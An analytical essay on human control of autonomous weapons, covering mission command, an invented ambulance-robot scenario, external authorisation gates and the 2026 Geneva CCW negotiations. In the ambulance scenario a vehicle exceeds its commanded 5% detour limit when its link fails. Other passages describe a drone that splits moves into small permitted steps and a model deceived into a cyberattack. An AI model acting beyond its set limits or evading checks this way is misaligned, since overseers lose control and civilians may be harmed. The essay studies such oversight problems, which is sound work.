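Their model is mission command, which began in the Prussian army and is now NATO's official philosophy. A commander explains what subordinates should achieve and why, and how much risk is acceptable, but leaves the method to them. If something unexpected happens, they should use their initiative to serve the commander's intent. A captain's attack is still considered part of the colonel's plan even if the colonel's radio has failed.

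Whether machines can be subordinates in this sense is less obvious. Bunker's 2020 assessment found that machines could accept risk but couldn't take part in mutual trust. On shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative, Bunker answered "yes and no". Hepworth and colleagues revise all four answers to "yes", though they say the understanding is only functional and the initiative is bounded. They agree that mutual trust is impossible, but think a commander's confidence in a tested machine can serve the same purpose.

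The new answers are based partly on an invented story about a casualty evacuation. The machine does well because the story was written that way, so it is weak evidence that real machines would do well. The story is more useful as a detailed example of what prior judgement would involve.

### A wounded soldier and a fallen tree

A munition strikes an armoured vehicle and badly injures a soldier nearby. Headquarters won't send a helicopter because of enemy air defences. The commander gives an uncrewed ground vehicle a spoken order to get the soldier to a surgeon.

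The vehicle's software proposes three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, and the safest is steep and slow. The commander chooses the one in between, a rough track under trees, and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. It must report at once if its risk of detection rises above normal. It must also notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle repeats the mission and main limits back to the commander, then sets off.

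Suppose the journey should take an hour, so the 5% limit is three minutes. The track turns out to be dusty, and the vehicle slows down to avoid raising a visible cloud. This adds 2–3%, or less than two minutes. The vehicle informs the commander, who agrees that the change is within the order.

Then a fallen tree blocks the track. A detour would add 7%, or a little over four minutes, so the vehicle sends a message asking for guidance. The message doesn't get through. The vehicle sends another, saying that it is in a communications dead zone and is taking the detour immediately. The commander receives this when the vehicle is already partway round, notes that the vehicle has exceeded its limit, and approves. The soldier reaches the surgeons alive, and the vehicle's software reviews the mission to improve later ones.

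Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working properly, because the vehicle served the commander's purpose when it could no longer follow the order exactly. Most people would probably want it to do the same, since waiting in the woods might have killed the soldier. But the prior-judgement view depends on the machine staying within the limits that a person set, and here it didn't, because the commander expected to be consulted above 5%. When the link failed, the vehicle moved from something close to consent mode to acting on its own authority, and the order had not provided for that.

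Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply to unarmed ambulances, but its rule for weapons would have produced the opposite result, because a weapon that can't finish within its limits and can't reach an operator has to stop. The difference makes sense because someone could die if the ambulance stops, while stopping most attacking weapons means a missed target. Hepworth and colleagues want their model to cover all military AI, including weapons, but a drone that "relaxed" its limits to catch an escaping convoy would be doing what the directive is meant to prevent.

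A human subordinate who goes beyond an order can also explain the choice and be punished for it, but the vehicle can't, so responsibility falls on a commander who didn't know about the detour until it had begun. That may be acceptable for a four-minute delay, but it would be much harder to accept for a strike, where approval might come after the explosion.

### Decisions that take effect later

An order for an autonomous weapon could include instructions for what the weapon should do if it loses its link. Devitt suggested something like this in 2023, in the work that introduced the term "meaningful human command". According to Hepworth and colleagues' summary, Devitt's "advance control directives" would define bounded actions that a system may take in a range of scenarios. The idea comes from advance care directives in medicine, in which people record what treatment they would want if they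 became unable to decide.

The comparison helps because we treat a patient's written instructions as the patient's own decision, even though the patient can't revise them while unconscious. But a doctor reads the instructions at the bedside and can notice that they don't fit the situation, and nobody can do this for a weapon that is out of contact. Patients also make these choices about their own bodies, while a commander's instructions may kill people who never agreed to them.

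Wood's argument that a machine can extend a person's will, as a thermostat does, doesn't require anyone to be able to intervene while the machine is running. A last will and testament is a more extreme case. The person who wrote it is dead by the time it takes effect and can't override anything, but we still say that they left the house to their niece. So a decision can be yours even if you can't intervene after making it.

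A defender of live override would struggle to reject this as a general point about decisions. The harder question is how much the person has to settle before launch. Two weapons may be equally impossible to recall but have orders that leave different amounts undecided. A weapon ordered to destroy the radar at a given position has to work out only how to get there, while one ordered to destroy anything that threatens the brigade also has to work out what counts as a threat, which is most of what we would want a commander to decide. The argument therefore supports weapons that nobody can recall, but only if their orders leave little of importance undecided.

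### When the facts change after launch

The main objection to prior judgement is that a good decision can go out of date between launch and strike. Defenders reply that the commander should limit how long the weapon searches, how large an area it covers and what type of target it may attack, so that the facts have little chance to change.

A simple calculation shows why this reply is strong. If civilian vehicles that look somewhat like the target turn up at a rate of *r* per square kilometre per hour, a weapon that searches *A* square kilometres for *T* hours will encounter about *r* × *A* × *T* of them. To take invented figures, let *r* be 0.02. A weapon that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours will encounter four such vehicles on average. One that searches 10 square kilometres for 15 minutes will encounter an average of 0.05, or about one in every 20 missions.

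If the weapon mistakes one in ten of these vehicles for its target, the long search leads to about four mistaken strikes in ten missions, and the short one to about one in 200 missions. The effects of limiting time and area multiply, so moderate cuts in both greatly reduce mistaken strikes. A limit on target type helps by reducing *r*. Many civilian vehicles look like an army lorry, but very little over the open sea looks like an anti-ship missile.

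A weapon that searches for 15 minutes will miss targets that it would have found in two hours, so commanders will sometimes want looser limits. Directive 3000.09 requires the time and area of a search to match the commander's intentions, and a commander who intends a long search over a wide area can satisfy that rule. The law of war and the senior review may still prevent such a search, but the directive sets no maximum that a reviewer could use to judge when a search is too long.

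### Changes that limits don't catch

The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant. If shelling starts in a nearby town and families leave by the road through the search area, *r* might rise fiftyfold. The short search would then meet 2.5 civilian vehicles per mission instead of 0.05. The weapon would still follow the limits that the planners had carefully chosen for a nearly empty road. Checking the road again just before launch would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't help if the families set off five minutes later.

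Limits also do little about changes that don't alter the target's appearance. A tank whose crew has just decided to surrender still meets the limits on target type, location and time. Shortening the search makes such a change less likely during any one mission, but someone or something still has to recognise a surrender if it happens.

The commander's own side may also change what it wants after launch. Suppose a commander launches a two-hour search at 11:30 and the governments agree a ceasefire at noon. Every limit still holds and the target is the right type, but nobody wants the strike any more. The directive's rule about stopping doesn't help, because it applies when a weapon can't complete its engagement as intended, and this one can still do what the commander intended at launch. A planner who knows that talks are under way could set an earlier cut-off or require a signal before the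 final attack. If nobody expected the ceasefire, the commander would need a working link to stop the strike.

Even a perfect set of limits can fail when the enemy interferes with the weapon. If false navigation signals place a drone inside its search area when it has actually left, it may continue its attack beyond the boundary. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and software errors among the causes of failure, and requires designers to guard against them. But if the weapon relies on its own software to detect that it has crossed the boundary, an error in that software can prevent both the limit and the instruction to stop from working.

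## The case for a technical check that blocks unauthorised action

A weapon's software can be wrong about whether the weapon has left its search area. One proposed safeguard, enforced authorisation, requires a mechanism outside the AI model to block each serious action that lacks valid authority, however high the model's confidence.

Burak Oktenli, who researches authority in autonomous systems, argues for a technical check that blocks unauthorised action in a June 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. US policy requires weapons to leave room for human judgement, but nothing built into the weapons guarantees that anyone exercises it before they act. In what Oktenli calls the authority gap, a commander holds the authority, but a machine exercises it in the seconds before anyone can intervene. He proposes designing the machine so that it physically can't act without authority.

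### Acting without authority

Suppose a drone strikes unless a supervisor objects, and the strike is over in two seconds. Oktenli argues that an action completed before a human can intervene "was, in practice, taken without authority". The commander has to answer for the result of a decision they didn't make.

A defender of prior judgement would object that the commander may have authorised the strike the day before by setting limits that covered it. That seems right, and Oktenli's claim is too broad if it makes every fast weapon unauthorised. But the claim still applies to an army that justifies a weapon by pointing to a supervisor who could never have stopped it. If the authority comes from limits set beforehand, a technical check should confirm that the strike falls within them before the weapon fires.

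Oktenli also worries that an autonomous system may break its work into many small actions that each look permissible alone but together cause harm. For example, a patrol drone near a border might be allowed to move up to two kilometres at a time without approval. Five such moves in the same direction could take it ten kilometres, perhaps into another country's airspace, without any single move breaking a rule.

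His remaining argument is that an enemy can deceive a model into taking actions it would otherwise refuse. In November 2025, an AI developer disclosed that a model had carried out most of a cyberattack on roughly 30 organisations. The attackers had deceived the model by presenting the attack as an authorised defensive exercise. A safeguard inside the model has the same blind spots as the model, so a deception that works on the model may also defeat the safeguard.

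### A gate outside the model

Oktenli counters this kind of deception by taking the decision about permission away from the model. The model proposes an action, and a separate gate lets it through only if the authority is valid. The model's own safeguards stay in place as a first layer, but the gate makes the final decision and is ideally backed by hardware that the AI system doesn't control. The gate can work without access to the model's internals, which is useful to armies that buy systems they can't fully inspect.

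*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a forerunner of the idea, an "ethical governor" designed for armed robots. The governor checks whether a proposed lethal response would break the laws of war or the rules of engagement. If it would, the governor blocks it and notifies the operator. Oktenli's gate instead checks whether someone with authority has permitted the action.

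*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues for a similar separation for a different reason. The paper responds to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military uses of the company's models. Wei and Shu argue that if the state owns the layer that authorises action, a supplier can't change an army's capabilities by updating or withdrawing a model. In their design, a model's output can never trigger force directly.

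To deal with slow human review, Oktenli would add a deadline to consent mode: the system would pause for a fixed time before any high-stakes action and abort if authority hadn't arrived by the end. Doctrine already puts the US counter-rocket gun in consent mode, but a crew can break doctrine. The gate would enforce the rule by not passing on a command to fire without authority.

The pause need not slow everything down. *When Human in the Loop Isn't the Same as Human Control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets another of Oktenli's proposals, "Strategic Latency", as adding delay only where an action can't be undone. Software would still combine sensor data and narrow down the options at full speed. The essay also raises the objection that a rival could exploit a known pause. For example, a missile launcher that can drive away in 20 seconds would escape during a 30-second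 hold.

A hold also fails if people misunderstand what ends it. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept launchers on standby so that firing would need a deliberate human step. As Americans for Responsible Innovation recount, a tactical director then ordered launchers to "ready" status, intending only to prepare them. This automatically triggered an engagement that hit a second friendly aircraft. Oktenli's gate would prevent this only if its engineers ensured that an order to get ready never counted as permission to fire.

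Finally, Oktenli would set the machine's authority according to the stakes. A machine could take minor, reversible actions alone, such as collecting more sensor data, but a strike that risks irreversible harm would need a person's approval. Authority would also move towards a human if trust in the sensor data fell, or if the proposed action didn't match the system's assessment.

Oktenli presents each remedy as the answer to one of his three problems, with grading as the answer to steps that are harmless individually. Grading may not solve that problem, because each of the patrol drone's five moves was low-stakes, and a gate that graded them one at a time would have allowed them all. The gate would need to keep a running total, such as the distance travelled towards the border, and someone would have to work out beforehand which totals matter.

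### Two actions and four outcomes

Oktenli's design has four possible outcomes: the system acts, hands the decision to a human, holds or aborts. In an invented example, a loitering munition circling above a road first proposes to move 500 metres for a better view. Later it proposes to strike a lorry parked near a clinic, and the gate allows 30 seconds for approval.

| Outcome | Moving for a better view | Striking the lorry |
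|---|---|---|
| Act | The new position is inside the permitted area, so the munition moves at once | An officer approves in time and the sensors still agree, so the munition strikes |
| Hand to a human | Two navigation sensors disagree, so an operator has to decide | The gate always sends this request to an officer, because a mistake could kill patients |
| Hold | The munition keeps circling while the operator looks | The munition keeps circling for up to 30 seconds |
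| Abort | The operator doesn't answer, so the munition stays where it is | The officer refuses or doesn't answer, so the munition breaks off |

The move is normally in pre-authorised mode and the strike is always in consent mode, even though the same munition proposes both. Aborting either does little harm, since the munition only loses a better view or misses a lorry, and it may get another chance at both. But if the software can repeat a request without limit, it might wear the officer down, so the design would also need a rule about repeated requests.

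### Proposals to decide earlier

Oktenli's gate still relies on an officer to make a good decision in those 30 seconds. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in another article for the Modern War Institute that late overrides are the least reliable way to correct a machine's mistakes. His example is a white van in a combat zone, where intelligence has linked a threat to a white van but offers little else. An operator would look at how the van moves, when it appears and how close it is to known threats. Santoro argues that engineers could build these cues into a model if they are systematic enough to guide a person, and that otherwise the operator is relying on intuition under stress.

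Someone also has to balance the risk of missing real threats against the risk of attacking harmless vans. Suppose 1,000 white vans pass and ten carry explosives. A cautious setting might catch six of the ten and wrongly flag five harmless vans, while a looser one might catch nine and wrongly flag 50. Santoro thinks commanders, lawyers and politicians should choose the balance when they design the system, because operators choosing van by van would be inconsistent. The operators would instead watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a change in the pattern of its attacks.

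Santoro's criticism is a serious one for Oktenli, who accepts part of it. Oktenli's *Military AI* op-ed describes an operator who sees that the machine is 87% confident and goes along with it. The machine has in effect made the decision, and the human has "supplied a signature". Oktenli's gate would still accept that signature. It can guarantee that no weapon fires without approval, but it can't guarantee that the person approving has used their own judgement.

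Santoro's argument is weaker when the officer has information the system lacks. It concerns an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses", and an officer who has just heard about a ceasefire on the radio has more. The two proposals are also compatible, since designers could choose the balance of errors and still include a gate that requires approval for the gravest strikes.

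In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that final approval comes too late for another reason. By the time a strike reaches a person for approval, the software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, so the person can only accept or reject what is left. Approving every earlier step would solve this but lose the speed that makes AI attractive. They would instead build the commander's intent into the software, where it would influence everything the system does.

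The model treats a system's behaviour as a mixture of frequencies, like a sound. Low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy limits, and high frequencies are quick reactions to local events. *A*(*f*) is the AI's behaviour at each frequency *f*, and *W*(*f*) is the weight that command gives to that frequency. Applying *W* to *A* gives *S*(*f*), the system's actual behaviour. If *W* multiplies *A*, as in an audio equaliser, then near a town, where command might set a weight of 0.25, a tendency to chase new contacts would fall from a strength of 0.8 to 0.2. Over open sea, a weight of 1 would leave it at 0.8.

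This could handle the patrol drone better than Oktenli's gate does, because the weights would affect each of the drone's moves. It is less convincing for strikes, because a munition either hits the lorry or doesn't, and a strength of 0.2 doesn't determine whether the strike is authorised. The model also includes no method for an officer to turn an order into a set of weights. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an earlier version of the proposal, included mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds. The proposal looks stronger with these checkpoints, although they make it much more like Oktenli's.

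### An unanswered request and an incoming missile

Under Oktenli's gate, as under any consent mode, a warship may sink if nobody answers while a missile is heading for it. Wei and Shu describe a related problem that arises when a model becomes unavailable. They write that a system that always stops may be safer than one that always proceeds, but that it is "strategically brittle" if nothing can take the model's place.

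One default doesn't suit every weapon because the better choice depends on how likely the target is to be a real threat and how many people would die from each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that the target is a real threat, *M* the number of people who die if the system wrongly holds its fire, and *H* the number who die if it wrongly shoots. On average, aborting results in *p* × *M* deaths and firing results in (1 − *p*) × *H*. Firing therefore results in fewer deaths when *p* is greater than *H* / (*H* + *M*).

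Suppose the ship has a crew of 300. If the only possible mistake is shooting down a friendly jet with two people on board, firing leads to fewer expected deaths when *p* is above 2/302, or about 0.7%. If the object might be an airliner carrying 200 people, the threshold rises to 200/500, or 40%. For the munition near the clinic, suppose missing the lorry leads to one death later and a mistaken strike kills 20 people. The threshold is then 20/21, or about 95%. These calculations are crude because they assume that every shot works, and the law doesn't let commanders simply trade lives in this way. Even so, aborting by default looks sensible near the clinic but dangerous on the ship.

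The check could have a different default for defence. Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, except in time-critical defensive systems. Operational commanders could also waive the rule, provided Congress is notified. The Pentagon's directive already exempts some defensive weapons from senior review.

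Such exceptions can grow. The drone specialist Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the 2023 directive made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, because it extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. An army could send a robot towards the enemy and then describe its gun as defensive.

Another reply is that the captain can authorise fire in advance. The captain could load a signed permission of limited scope into the gate, which would then let the gun fire at anything that met the conditions. The ship would keep its protection, and the gun couldn't fire in harbour if the permission covered only the open sea. The captain would still be relying on a judgement made beforehand. The gate makes the limits harder to break, but it doesn't help if the captain chose the wrong ones.

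A ship may also have other ways to defend itself after an abort. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of similar checks for robots, lists modified commands, safe stops, backup controllers and referral to a human among the possible responses to a blocked action. If the gate blocked the gun, the ship could still release decoys, which might not stop the missile but would be far less dangerous to an airliner than gunfire.

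### A gate that relies on the same sensors

A gate can confirm that an officer approved a strike and still let a munition hit a bus, if the officer and the gate both rely on the same software and it misidentified the bus as a tank. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that AI models can give wrong answers with high confidence when conditions differ from their training data. The Pentagon's Maven targeting software was first trained on Middle Eastern data and was little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there. An enemy can also cause such mistakes deliberately. Researchers have used pieces of tape to make image-recognition software mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

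How much the gate helps depends on whether it uses evidence independent of the model. Suppose the model misidentifies one target in 20. If a gate with separate sensors caught nine out of ten of these mistakes, the rate would fall to one in 200, whereas a gate that used only the model's label would leave it at one in 20.

Oktenli offers a partial reply in his op-ed. A confidence score of 87% means almost nothing unless engineers tested the system in similar conditions, and the screen doesn't show whether they did. He wants systems to show whether a case falls within the tested range and to transfer authority to a human automatically when it doesn't. This should help when a model trained in a desert is used in snow. It won't help against a decoy that looks like an ordinary tank, because the case will seem to be within the range. It also sends the most unusual cases to a person under time pressure.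 Santoro would ask why we should expect that person to do better than a model trained on extensive data.

### Prototypes and simulations

These are all proposals, and apparently no one has published a test of them on a fielded weapon. Arkin and colleagues built and demonstrated a prototype of their governor, but *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use it.

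Oktenli has simulated a related design, described in *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research abstract for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The design grades authority by how far the machine can trust its sensors. The software compares several sensors and produces a trust score between 0 and 1. It multiplies a base level of authority by this score and by two other factors, which depend on the level of trust and on changes in it. With a base of 1, a trust score of 0.6 and invented factors of 0.5 and 0.9, authority would be 0.27. As authority falls, a robot slows to half speed, then to quarter speed while it returns home, and finally switches off its motors. Trust has to stay high for some time before the robot regains authority.

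In 350 simulated runs across seven hostile scenarios, 3.4% of this system's actions were unsafe, compared with 42.3% for a simple on-off threshold and 18.7% for Simplex, an older method that switches between controllers. The results are encouraging, but they come from the designer's own simulations. Oktenli says the work is at an early stage and that everything depends on whether the trust score still works with real sensor noise.

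To find out, he proposed 75 runs with a small rover built from $484 of parts, with faults such as blocked sensors and phantom obstacles. No results appear to be public. The test would count an action as unsafe if the rover exceeded the speed or turning limit for its current level of authority. Good results would therefore show that a robot can slow down when its sensors become unreliable, which is much easier than recognising that an approved target is a bus.

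## What states agreed in Geneva in 2026

Governments have sought international rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states gave the job to a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The group had to write a "set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, "without prejudging its nature". This meant that any member state could block the text, and that the experts had to agree on rules before anyone had decided whether they would be binding.

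### The December 2025 draft

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a working draft known as the rolling text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, contains wording the group had provisionally accepted. Its central sentence calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of LAWS comply with international law.

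The term "context-appropriate" left the main dispute unresolved. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the Chair had asked in 2025 whether the term meant that people could sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance before a weapon selects its target. On that reading, a captain who sets the limits for a ship's gun may have exercised all the control the situation requires. A supporter of live override could accept the same term and argue that someone must be able to intervene when a drone is searching a public road.

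The draft also lists measures that states "should" take. A human should assess the legal obligations. Users should be able to anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can carry out by itself. The weapon should operate within a defined perimeter, and states should restrict its use to military objects.

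Under another measure, a weapon shouldn't be able to modify its mission parameters significantly "without human intervention". This is the closest the draft comes to the enforced-authorisation view, because it would stop software from rewriting the limits a person set. But the measure leaves "significantly" undefined, so a drone that kept extending its search area in small steps might never breach it.

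### What "and/or" permits

Under the draft, states should ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A weapon could therefore satisfy the measure through timely deactivation, one of these mechanisms, or both.

Suppose a loitering munition has a radio link that lets an operator switch it off, but no timer. If an enemy jams the link, nothing ends the search. A second munition has no link and destroys itself after two hours. Nobody can stop it before then, even if a column of refugees enters the area after ten minutes. A third has both a link and a timer, so the operator can switch it off if refugees appear, and the timer still works if the link fails.

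The draft accepts all three designs. "And" would have required the third, which includes some form of live override. "And/or" requires no more than "or" does, since a state that may choose either safeguard can always install both. Supporters of a live-override requirement had therefore lost on this clause months before the final session, although it mentions deactivation first and could easily be misread as a promise of human intervention.

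The draft also doesn't define "timely". If a munition strikes four seconds after it finds a target and the operator needs ten seconds to switch it off, the operator can prevent a second strike but not the first.

### Ireland's proposal and the air-defence problem

The final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a new rolling text from June, a draft report from July, and further suggestions from the Chair. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the debate about human control, but it is a speech-recognition transcript, so its wording may be slightly off.

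The argument centred on paragraph 36. The Chair had suggested that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine, from the anticipated effects of the attack, that using the weapon will comply with the law. Norway read this as suggesting that a determination before activation is enough. It said this is sometimes true but not always, because Article 57 also requires constant care, which means people must reassess when circumstances change.

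Pakistan objected to the word "provided", calling it "a question of grammar" with large consequences. If a state can satisfy the paragraph by making a determination, the determination could replace control, although it was supposed to be the reason for control. A commander who decided in good faith that a two-hour search would be lawful could meet the requirement regardless of whether anyone could control the weapon afterwards.

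Ireland proposed a remedy that would require humans to make the necessary judgements and to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the weapon was running. This was the strongest wording on human intervention in the debate, and both Norway and Pakistan credited the proposal to Ireland.

Singapore doubted that anyone could put the phrase into practice, because a person is unlikely to have the "cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully" when a system defends against threats that arrive within seconds. Singapore also thought that the phrase implied constant human control, which seemed to contradict the idea of autonomy.

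Norway replied that the phrase required less than Singapore feared. On Norway's reading, if the law requires someone to make a judgement at a particular time, that person must be able to apply the result to the system at that time. Norway had also drafted its own version, explicitly stating that control need not be constant or direct, but requiring the capacity to act "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances".

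This seems to answer Singapore's example. Before switching on the gun, a captain decides that firing at fast, low objects over open sea will be lawful, and sets the gun's firing conditions to match. If nothing relevant changes in the next eight seconds, the law probably doesn't require a new judgement, so it doesn't matter that the captain can't make one. It would matter if the captain learned that an airliner was approaching, but there might then be time to switch the gun off before it fired.

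Norway's reading is much harder to satisfy for a munition that searches roads for two hours. Circumstances can easily change enough during the search to require a new judgement, and without a link nobody could act on it. Ireland's wording might therefore have allowed the automatic ship's gun but ruled out some long searches beyond radio contact. Armies want weapons that can carry out such searches when an enemy jams their links, which may explain some of the resistance better than air defence does.

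The United States had made a similar-sounding proposal which, according to Pakistan, was that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, including measures taken before use. Pakistan welcomed this but said that the two sides disagreed about what "giving effect" requires. If it requires only care and diligence, a careful commander has complied "whatever the system was capable of doing". Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. The same distinction separates the prior-judgement view from the live-override view, since a planner can be careful without being able to stop anything later.

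### The order of two nouns

Delegations also disagreed about whether to write "human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment". "Human" can apply to both nouns in the first phrase but only to "judgment" in the second, so the second might allow something other than a person to exercise control.

Israel supported the second. It said that combining judgement and control in one concept could lead people to think that a human must control the system throughout its operation. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Israel also objected to the Chair's requirement that humans determine whether each use will be lawful. It wanted paragraph 36 to require a lawful outcome without prescribing how people decide.

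The United Kingdom, which also preferred the new order, gave the fullest account of how judgement and control could fit together. In its account, the law addresses people, who make "legally salient judgments" about expected harm and military advantage, and measures of control put those judgements into practice. Some of these measures govern people, such as rules on who may activate a weapon, while others govern equipment. The UK concluded that human judgement is essential, but that human control is only one part of the control that lawful use may require.

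A software boundary around a search area illustrates the UK's point. An officer judges that strikes inside the boundary would be lawful, and the software turns the munition back at the edge without human input. It would be odd to say that the munition is uncontrolled at that moment.

Pakistan told the meeting that humans set the area, the duration and the types of target, and that "there is no other actor who would do these things". Omitting "human" before "control" could suggest that a machine might control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise asked the delegations to attach "human" to both words.

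The UK and Pakistan seem to have meant different things by "control". Pakistan meant setting the boundary, while the UK's account also included enforcing it. One sentence could have covered both, and some delegations thought the Chair's text already did. Greece accepted the inverted order because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Norway called the inversion "a major concession" but was willing to consider it if the surrounding paragraphs kept the essence of human control.

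### Control over effects

The ICRC, which did not fully side with either group, agreed that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control over a weapon itself. It said the law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

An army that fences off and guards a minefield cannot control any mine once it is armed, but it has a good deal of control over whom the mines can injure. A drone supervisor with a stop button and a poor picture of the target can stop the weapon but has little control over whom it injures.

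This makes the ICRC's position less strict than a demand for live override in every case, and is consistent with its earlier acceptance of self-destruct mechanisms for weapons that users can't stop in time. But the ICRC also shared New Zealand's concern that compliance requires action as well as a determination. A commander who can't limit a weapon's effects after launch must therefore have limited them sufficiently beforehand.

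For the same reason, the ICRC asked states to set tighter limits on targets, restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. A weapon that searches for civilian lorries borrowed by the military, which are targets only while they carry troops, is more likely to strike something protected. According to a summary of its August working paper (2026), the ICRC also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly.

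### A minimum or a menu

By the final session, the December measures had become paragraph 38, and states disagreed about whether all of them applied to every weapon. Egypt and the ICRC wanted them to, and the ICRC warned that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or duration, and that diluting them further could make them meaningless. Canada denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations. Israel regarded them as practical tools for particular situations and wanted the list to begin with "can include, where appropriate". The Chair's compromise made the list neither mandatory nor optional. Norway called this "quite clever", and Pakistan could accept it if it couldn't get a mandatory list.

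The Chair had also dropped the reference to the number of engagements, reasoning that "scale of operation" already covered it. Nigeria, Norway, the ICRC and others asked for it to be restored. Norway explained that a weapon could be limited to a certain number of engagements before someone had to authorise it again.

Suppose a swarm has permission for three strikes, its software has learned to mistake a common type of farm vehicle for a rocket launcher, and 12 of these vehicles are in the area. The swarm strikes three and then waits for a person, who may notice the mistake. Without the limit on engagements, it could strike all 12 without leaving its area or exceeding its time limit. The limit turns pre-authorised mode into consent mode after a fixed number of strikes. Singapore's objection is weaker against this limit because nobody has to react within seconds, although a ship facing a large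 salvo would still need a high limit.

### What the adopted text kept and lost

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on the night of 4 September, as Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) confirms. The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 compared it with the June draft in 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) and found that many safeguards had gone. Most of them were already in the December text, so the two ends of the negotiation compare as follows:

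| Subject | December 2025 draft | Report adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a LAWS | A "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target | A combination "operating together" that is capable of doing so in a way that results in loss of life |
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
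| Effects that users can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Prohibits use | Omits the prohibition |
| Weapons that can't comply with IHL | States shall refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them | Omits the clause |
| Number of engagements | Among the limits on scale | Omits the limit |
| Mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Omits the clause, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
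| Changes to targeting functions | States should review them for compliance with IHL | Omits the clause |

The June draft had also said that states should be able to predict, trust, trace and explain what a weapon does. None of these terms appears in the final report. Türkiye had argued that absolute predictability wasn't a realistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan had answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability.

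The most important provision left out may be the ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit. The United States argued that the ban duplicated the rule that states must use LAWS only in line with international law. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm from the information available, but doesn't require that a weapon's effects be foreseen for its use to be lawful. Austria saw no problem with the ban because it had long been in the text without objection.

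If the ICRC is right that existing law requires control over effects, the omission doesn't change what is lawful. But states disagree about whether the law requires this, as Israel's argument shows, and the deleted sentence would have helped to settle the matter. The US argument is therefore not very convincing, because repeating a requirement is useful when states dispute it.

In its September assessment, Human Rights Watch credits the report with affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and with restricting systems that can't comply. The organisation also says that Russia and the United States were among the states that weakened the text.

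The new definition replaces "functionally integrated" with "operating together", which makes it broader in one respect. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari points out that the old phrase limited the definition to components that a weapon needs to work. The new phrase could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a separate program checks it and any of several launchers fires. The combination could change from one strike to the next, so it might not be possible to say in advance what the system consisted of. The Chair maintained that the two phrases meant the same thing. If Sari is right, it may also be hard to say which person is "operating the system" and could intervene.

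Another United Nations transcript records two further understandings from the Chair. First, whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, not on its purpose or main function. A gun that can fire without a human would apparently count even if doctrine kept it in consent mode. Second, the Chair distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that personnel have identified, from a class of targets. A system that chooses its own targets from a class falls within the definition. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction, which is also hard to apply to a formation that scatters.

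### Türkiye's reading

A few hours before the report was adopted, Türkiye asked for its interpretation of the text to be recorded. It said that the references to "control and human judgment" create no standards beyond existing IHL and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye takes "must" in the text to reflect obligations that each state already has. Türkiye never joined Additional Protocol I, and it added that accepting the text did not mean accepting these rules as customary law.

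Türkiye also commented on paragraph 36(d), which it reads as still allowing a weapon to navigate and protect itself autonomously "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". On this reading, which reflects the prior-judgement view, a drone could fire at whatever threatens it without further human approval if a person had authorised self-defence before launch.

Türkiye's comment is hard to reconcile with Hankyoreh 21's finding that the clause on mission parameters disappeared. The numbering had apparently changed during the week, so the 36(d) Türkiye cited was probably part of the list of measures that delegations had debated as paragraph 38. Negotiators resumed work after Türkiye spoke and may have removed the clause that evening. Alternatively, 36(d) may concern something else, such as deactivation, and Türkiye may have wanted to prevent its use to restrict what a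 drone does within its orders.

One state's statement doesn't bind the others, but it shows how little a government commits to if it reads the agreed words narrowly. Norway and Türkiye could both join the consensus, although Norway thought people must sometimes be able to reassess an attack after activation and Türkiye emphasised what people had authorised beforehand.

### A mandate to "elaborate"

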